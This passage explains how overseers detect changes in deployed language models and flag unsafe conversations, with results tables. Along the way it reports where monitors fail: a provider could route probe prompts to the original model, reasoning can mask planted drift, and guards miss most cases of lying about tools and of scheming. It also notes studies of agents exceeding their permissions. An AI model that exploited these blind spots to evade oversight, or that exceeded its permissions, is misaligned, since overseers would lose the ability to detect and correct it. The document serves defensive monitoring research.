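The auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The same request gives slightly different numbers each time, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The auditor therefore repeats the request, ten times in the main experiments, and averages each token's logprob. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest logprob on that list. The score is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

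| Token | Old average | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.50 | 0.10 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.15 | 0.15 |
| Score | | | 0.10 |

A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a score of 0.10. The score gives every listed token equal weight, whereas KL weights each token by its probability. A listed token that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% therefore adds as much to the score as one that rises from 5% to 50%.

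One prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all of its weights, and so affect its answers to almost everything. The shortest prompt tested was only about one percentage point worse than the longest, which had 33 tokens.

### How small a change the tests detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare tests. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting 0.1% to 100% of its weights. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The AUC in the next table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

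| Test | AUC | Cost of a year's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply to each prompt per hour. Each test compares ten replies per prompt with ten earlier ones, so at this rate collecting a full new sample takes ten hours.

The first two tests differ much more clearly in cost than in overall accuracy, where their confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Logprob tracking's advantage is largest for small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra test needed about 6% to be missing and Model Equality Testing needed half of the weights to be missing.

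All three tests did badly at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. But the LoRA versions in TinyChange had barely changed. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark used a very low learning rate of one millionth, so these results are weak evidence about LoRA training at more typical settings.

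### Getting similar sensitivity from text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. Their 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. If two tokens' raw scores (logits) differ by g, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is exp(g/T). Tokens with equal logits are equally likely at any temperature. If an update then makes their logits differ by 0.01, the ratio is only 1.01 at temperature 1 but about 22,000 at temperature 0.001. At low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can turn an even split into the same answer almost every time.

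The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, the auditor then uses total variation to compare three new answers to each of five prompts with 50 stored answers. On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

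### What monitoring found on live services

The logprob researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect a fixed version. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

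The live alarm was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It went off only when the score exceeded 1.0, which means the listed probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single fine-tuning step would probably not have set it off. The alarm also compared each day with the day before, so it could miss gradual drift.

B3IT found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog supports one of these findings, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that these alarms can detect a real substitution, but it is only one case.

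A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two rounds of simulated conversations with users who show signs of delusional thinking. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5, accessed through its programming interface, showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. By October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin. A change detector would have raised the same alarm whether the model had improved or become worse. The study also found large differences between the programming interface and the ordinary chat interface, so an auditor who tests one can't assume the result applies to the other.

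### Sensitivity and relevance to harm

Change detectors can raise an alarm even when the provider serves the right model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit companies that resell access to other companies' models. The researchers ask five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a colour, 50 times each. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question with a stored record, and a combined test can raise the alarm if the answers to just one question have changed strongly. In a benchmark of 16 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit reliably distinguished an honest service from one that had substituted another model. Each audit cost less than five cents for the four models whose costs the researchers calculated.

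They then changed only the model's instructions or settings. When the changes were minor, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A user who assumed every failure meant the model had been substituted would often accuse an honest reseller. An undisclosed instruction could also be harmful, but the audit doesn't distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones.

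Distance from the reference is only loosely related even to ordinary performance. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of Llama services and found that MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between the two services' scores on a programming test.

Sensitive tests can also miss harmful changes. A provider could recognise the prompt "x" and send it to the original model. A backdoor, or a hidden instruction that affects only medical questions, might leave the reply to "x" almost unchanged. Behavioural questions about the affected subject are more likely to detect these changes.

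Overall behavioural scores can also miss a large change in one kind of behaviour. In a pilot for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's average score across seven kinds of behaviour by 2.6 percentage points, well within the noise, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Testing a monitor with planted changes

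Planting changes of known size shows what a monitor can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Each model then answered 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Another language model sorted the answers, and only those that clearly declined counted as aligned.

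Each version answered every question twice, to show how often the monitor reports a difference when there is none. The monitor did so in 2 of 40 cases, as expected at the 5% level. Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. This was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 8 to 11 for Llama. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

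The table shows the results for Qwen. The last row tracks how far the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with seeking power.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
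| Internal reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged, and Kaplan could rule out drift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a share of aligned answers 30 points lower. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor should test both settings. These results come from small models with one kind of planted harm, and larger models may behave differently.

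The internal reading closely followed the share of harmful answers in the training data, but it wasn't specific to harm. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did, without making the model more self-interested. The reading therefore has the same weakness as logprobs, and Kaplan recommends comparing it with the reading from a model that had matching harmless training.

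Comparing with the harmless fine-tune isolates the effect of the harmful answers, but an auditor who wants to know whether the assessed model has changed should compare with the original model. The harmless fine-tuning, which used correct advice, lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. These figures come from an unplanned analysis of only 35 requests, but a loss of that size would matter, and using the harmless fine-tune as the reference would hide it.

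The same approach can test a change detector. Kaplan's fine-tunes used LoRA with a learning rate 40 times TinyChange's, so they would be a good test of whether logprob tracking detects LoRA training at more realistic settings. An auditor who can't fine-tune a closed model can instead replace 1%, 5% and 20% of its stored replies with another model's, and record how often the monitor detects the swap. The trials should also include harmless changes, such as a new server or a neutral system prompt. If harmless changes set off the alarm as often as harmful ones do, an alarm is a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of harm.

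### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the auditor should first repeat the test with new samples, check that their own settings haven't changed, and look for an announcement from the provider. At the rate found by logprob tracking, less than one alarm per endpoint per year, the auditor has plenty of time for these checks.

To find out what changed, an auditor who has stored answers from other models can use Miao and colleagues' method to calculate which model makes the new answers most probable. In simulations with 15 candidates, it picked the right one 98% of the time from five answers to each question. It can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. But it always picks one of the stored models, so the closest match may be misleading if the provider has fine-tuned the original model.

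Whatever the cause, the auditor needs to repeat the safety questions from the original assessment and report each behaviour separately. The same judge should score the old and new answers, as with behaviour categories, so the auditor needs to keep the old answers.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes many more questions. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version, in line with the earlier formula for a single rare category. Replies to different wordings of the same question aren't independent, so the number needed can be up to three times as large.

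The same applies to agents. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions during tasks with several steps. On tasks where an agent did this at least once in four runs, it did so in about 83% to 86% of the runs on average. An auditor who can do 400 runs will therefore usually learn more from 400 different tasks than from 100 tasks run four times each. The tasks should also be as long as those in real use, because a one-token test of the model can't detect problems that build up as an agent works. *Agent Drift* projects that such problems could lower task success by 42%, but that figure comes from a simulation.

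Official guidance offers little help in deciding how to respond to a detected change. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) summarise three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one participant pointed out that it is often unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. The report imposes no duties, though it notes that US federal agencies have separate continuous monitoring requirements. Auditors and operators therefore have to agree in advance how large a change in each behaviour would justify suspending the system, and who has the authority to suspend it.

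## Flagging single unusual inputs and outputs

Some overseers score items one by one to catch a single dangerous prompt or reply that a drift alarm would miss. The simplest score, improbability under the reference, misses items that are unusual because they are too predictable. Image models have even rated unfamiliar pictures as more probable than pictures like those they were trained on. Scores based on a model's internal activations avoid some of these failures. In recent tests on language models, they flagged some harmful conversations that a trained safety classifier missed, but they also flagged a lot of material that was new but harmless.

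### Surprisal and reverse KL

The score −log q(x) is called surprisal. A reply with a probability of 1% under the reference has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, and one with a probability of one in a million has 13.8. Averaging surprisal over the new model's outputs gives

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

On the right, the first sum is the entropy of the new distribution, which measures how varied its outputs are, and the second is the reverse KL. A model that becomes more repetitive can therefore move away from the reference while its average anomaly score falls.

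Suppose the reference model gives a stock reply half the time and each of 50 other replies 1% of the time. The stock reply has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and each of the others 4.61, so the average is 2.65. If a new model always gives the stock reply, reverse KL rises from 0 to 0.69 nats, but average surprisal falls from 2.65 to 0.69 and entropy from 2.65 to 0. An operator who watched only average surprisal would think the model had become more normal. This mistake is realistic because training for reward often makes outputs less varied.

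The log ratio avoids the problem by subtracting the item's surprisal under the new model, but it requires probabilities from both models. A filter on users' prompts usually has no model of the new prompts to supply p, so it must use surprisal or one of the scores below.

### Items that are too ordinary

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and each tail 2.303. An ordinary run of 100 flips has about 90 heads and 10 tails, for a total surprisal of 32.5 nats. A run of 100 heads totals only 10.5 nats.

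All heads is the most probable single run, yet it occurs by chance only about once in 38,000 attempts. Only one run is all heads, while about 17 trillion have exactly ten tails. A filter that flags only improbable items will never flag the all-heads run, because no run has a lower surprisal. The teacher that learned to send empty messages is a similar case in text, because the reference model soon came to assign them high probability.

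*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a two-sided test that flags an item, or a batch of items, if its average surprisal is too far above or below the reference's entropy. With a tolerance of 15 nats, the test passes runs with 4 to 16 tails. It flags the all-heads run, whose surprisal is 22 nats below the average, but it also flags about 2.8% of ordinary runs.

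For a real model, the operator estimates the entropy from the average surprisal of reference items and sets the tolerance using items kept out of training. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) applies the test to single images, with an upper and a lower threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of reference images that fall outside them.

The test still reduces each item to one number. Ten tails followed by 90 heads passes because its surprisal is exactly typical, although anyone looking at the run would be suspicious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) makes the same point about images. Nearly all familiar items pass a typicality test, but unfamiliar ones may also pass.

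### Image models that preferred unfamiliar pictures

The typicality test was a response to the finding that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, then used it to score photos of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, while the house numbers averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so Glow favoured the house numbers by about 2,300 nats per image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images. The effect didn't appear in reverse, when Glow was trained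 on house numbers and scored CIFAR-10.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses the formula for average surprisal to explain how a good model can do this. House-number photos are simpler than animal photos, so they have lower entropy. If the difference in entropy is larger than the KL between the house numbers and the model, the house numbers get the lower average surprisal.

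Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this by adding random noise to the house-number photos, which raises their entropy. A small amount was enough for the likelihood to separate them almost perfectly from CIFAR-10. In another experiment, they replaced every test image with pure noise, using stronger noise for less familiar images, and the separation was about as good as when they added noise to the images. The likelihood depended mostly on randomness and hardly at all on what the pictures showed.

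On this pair of datasets, Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test detected 42% of batches of two house-number photos and every batch of ten, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But when the model was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the surprisals of CIFAR-10 photos overlapped almost completely with those of new faces, so no threshold could separate them.

### Scores that depend on the units

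A more basic objection is that changing the measurement scale can change which items look unusual. For continuous data, a model gives a density, which is probability per unit of measurement. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one second. Measured in seconds, the shortest waits have the highest density, and a wait of 0.001 seconds has 2.7 times the density of a one-second wait. On a logarithmic scale, the same short wait has only 1/368 of the density of the one-second wait, which makes it a clear outlier.

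Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that rescaling the data can give the points almost any densities without losing information. Even a perfect density model can therefore rank anomalies wrongly, and the typicality test has the same weakness. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because rescaling affects both equally, but using it requires guessing a second distribution that describes the anomalies.

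*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible score if anomalies are uniformly distributed. Anomalies that are uniform in seconds are not uniform in log seconds, so using likelihood means making an unstated assumption about how anomalies are distributed.

Text has probabilities instead of densities, so a change of scale doesn't affect its surprisal. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that someone still has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose half of all replies are refusals, spread equally over 1,000 wordings. Each wording then has a surprisal of 7.6 nats, while a fixed error message that makes up 1% of replies has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Every refusal therefore scores as more unusual than the error message, although refusals as a group are 50 times as common.

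### How likelihood stands in 2026

Kim and Yoon compared several scores on pairs of image datasets. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. The score in the last column is based on the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set, measured on features from a network pretrained on a large collection of photos.

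| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

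The first row still shows the 2018 failure. Typicality fixes it but does worse than chance on faces, and the likelihood ratio fails badly when its second distribution is a poor guess. Nearest-neighbour similarity performs much better than the others, but the comparison is uneven because only it used a pretrained network.

Likelihood also works better on pretrained features than on pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) calculated it on such features in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* and matched the best existing methods. They conclude that properties of pixel data, not likelihood itself, cause the poor results on pixels. Le Lan and Dinh's theorem still applies to features, but good features seem to be a much better representation than pixels. However, *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution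 Detection* (2026) describes generative models as worse at out-of-distribution detection than dedicated discriminative ones.

### Scores from outputs and activations

KL matching uses a classifier's output probabilities. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) uses the typical output distribution for each class as a template. The score for a new input is the smallest KL from its output distribution to any template.

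Suppose a classifier sorts requests into billing, technical and complaint, and typically gives the right class 90% and the others 5% each. A request with outputs of 45%, 45% and 10% scores 0.75 nats, so KL matching may flag it. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that the classifier confidently labels as billing scores zero. KL matching therefore detects unusual uncertainty but misses anything the classifier is confidently wrong about. In the original tests, it did about as well as a simpler score, the classifier's largest raw output. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the computation KL matching requires grows with the square of the number of classes. With one template for each of 100,000 tokens, scoring a single output would involve 10 billion terms.

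The Mahalanobis distance uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The operator records these for reference items and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new item with activations z, the squared distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how many standard deviations an activation is from the mean, allowing for correlations. A small shift in a direction where activations vary little can therefore count for more than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot. If activations follow a normal distribution, their surprisal is half of D² plus a constant, so both measures rank activations in the same order.

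Scoring an item by its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, can fail when the reference data form more than one cluster. If half the reference items lie near −3 on some scale and half near 3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation about 3. A new item at 0 then gets the lowest possible score, even though no reference item is close to it. Nearest-neighbour distance would give it a score of about 3, which is high compared with the scores of ordinary items.

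Nearest-neighbour distance has a different weakness. If the reference sample contains one jailbreak, every close copy of it scores near zero, whereas one bad item barely changes a mean and covariance estimated from thousands. Nearest-neighbour distance also misses differences that the embeddings don't capture, which can include the difference between an instruction and its reverse.

The choice of layer matters for all activation scores. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of backdoors in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2. It therefore scores how the activations change between each layer and the next, and combines the results.

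### Finding failures a safety classifier has never seen

The most useful test for an overseer is whether these scores improve detection when combined with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They then added anomaly scores to the guard's score. The perplexity score is the exponential of the average surprisal per token under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The Mahalanobis score uses the guard model's activations at the last token.

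The table shows the share of each type of failure that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
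| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

(The averages in the paper are higher, at 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both, because they include harmful conversations like those in the training data.)

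The anomaly scores clearly help with jailbreaks and scheming. They hardly help with deception about tools or with insecure code, where even the best combination misses more than 90% of cases. Perplexity does badly there because only a few tokens are odd, and averaging over the conversation dilutes them, as it does with KL per token. Flattery affects many tokens, so perplexity works better on it. The perplexity score also counts only high perplexity as anomalous, so an endlessly repeated phrase would score as especially normal.

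Feng and colleagues report that a guard model with anomaly scores can catch more failures than a guard model 20 times larger without them. This held for their Qwen2.5 models but not for Gemma 2. With Qwen2.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores caught 29.9% of the seven unseen failures, and the 32-billion-parameter guard alone caught 28.5%. With Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores caught 27.4%, and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone caught 32.9%.

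### Detection without any unsafe examples

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested activation scores without a guard model. They fitted each detector to activations from about 206,000 safe examples, then tested it on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The table gives the share of unsafe items caught when 5% of safe items raise a false alarm. A supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples, shows how well detection can work when the harms are already known.

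| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 96% | 91% | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Mahalanobis | 46% | 41% | 46% | 42% | 64% |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 66% | 38% | 64% | 73% | 62% |
| Sparse features, learned per cluster | 69% | 45% | 58% | 72% | 64% |

The mixture can fit reference data that forms several separate groups, which probably explains its large advantage over Mahalanobis on three of the models. The last method translates activations into thousands of features, with only about a hundred active at once. It groups the safe examples into clusters and learns which features are needed to reconstruct each cluster's activations. An item scores high if its cluster's features reconstruct its activations poorly.

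Chen, Kur and colleagues argue that any successful detector must exploit this local structure, explicitly or implicitly. Their evidence for exploiting it explicitly is modest. Across these five models, the sparse method averaged an AUC of 0.909, while the mixture, which uses no sparse features, averaged 0.903. Selecting the most frequently active features separately for each cluster gave 0.790, much worse than the 0.904 from using one selection for all clusters.

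AUC can also be a poor guide to how well a filter will work. Mahalanobis had a slightly higher AUC on Llama 3 than on Gemma 4 (0.913 and 0.901), but it caught 41% of unsafe items on Llama 3 and 64% on Gemma 4. An operator should compare detectors at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle.

### Harmless novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors mistake distance between features, or a classifier's uncertainty, for novelty, and that larger models and combined scores don't remove the resulting errors. An overseer also faces the problem that even a truly novel item may be harmless.

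Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language their detectors had not learned from. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, while adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. When the researchers included 20 safe Swahili conversations in the Mahalanobis reference data, that share fell to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the unsafe test sets. However, none of those sets consisted of harmful Swahili conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would still catch them.

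Chen, Kur and colleagues had similar trouble with two kinds of harmless text that were missing from their safe data. When they included these among the safe test items, the AUC of one sparse-feature method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the AUC to at least 0.96. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the detector had been adjusted using examples of the harms it was meant to find.

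Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 39% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of safe ones. Reviewers would read about 250 harmless conversations for each harmful one they found. They can add the false alarms to the reference data, as in the Swahili test. Each addition makes similar conversations look more normal, so the operator should also plant harmful examples of the same kind and check that the filter still flags them.
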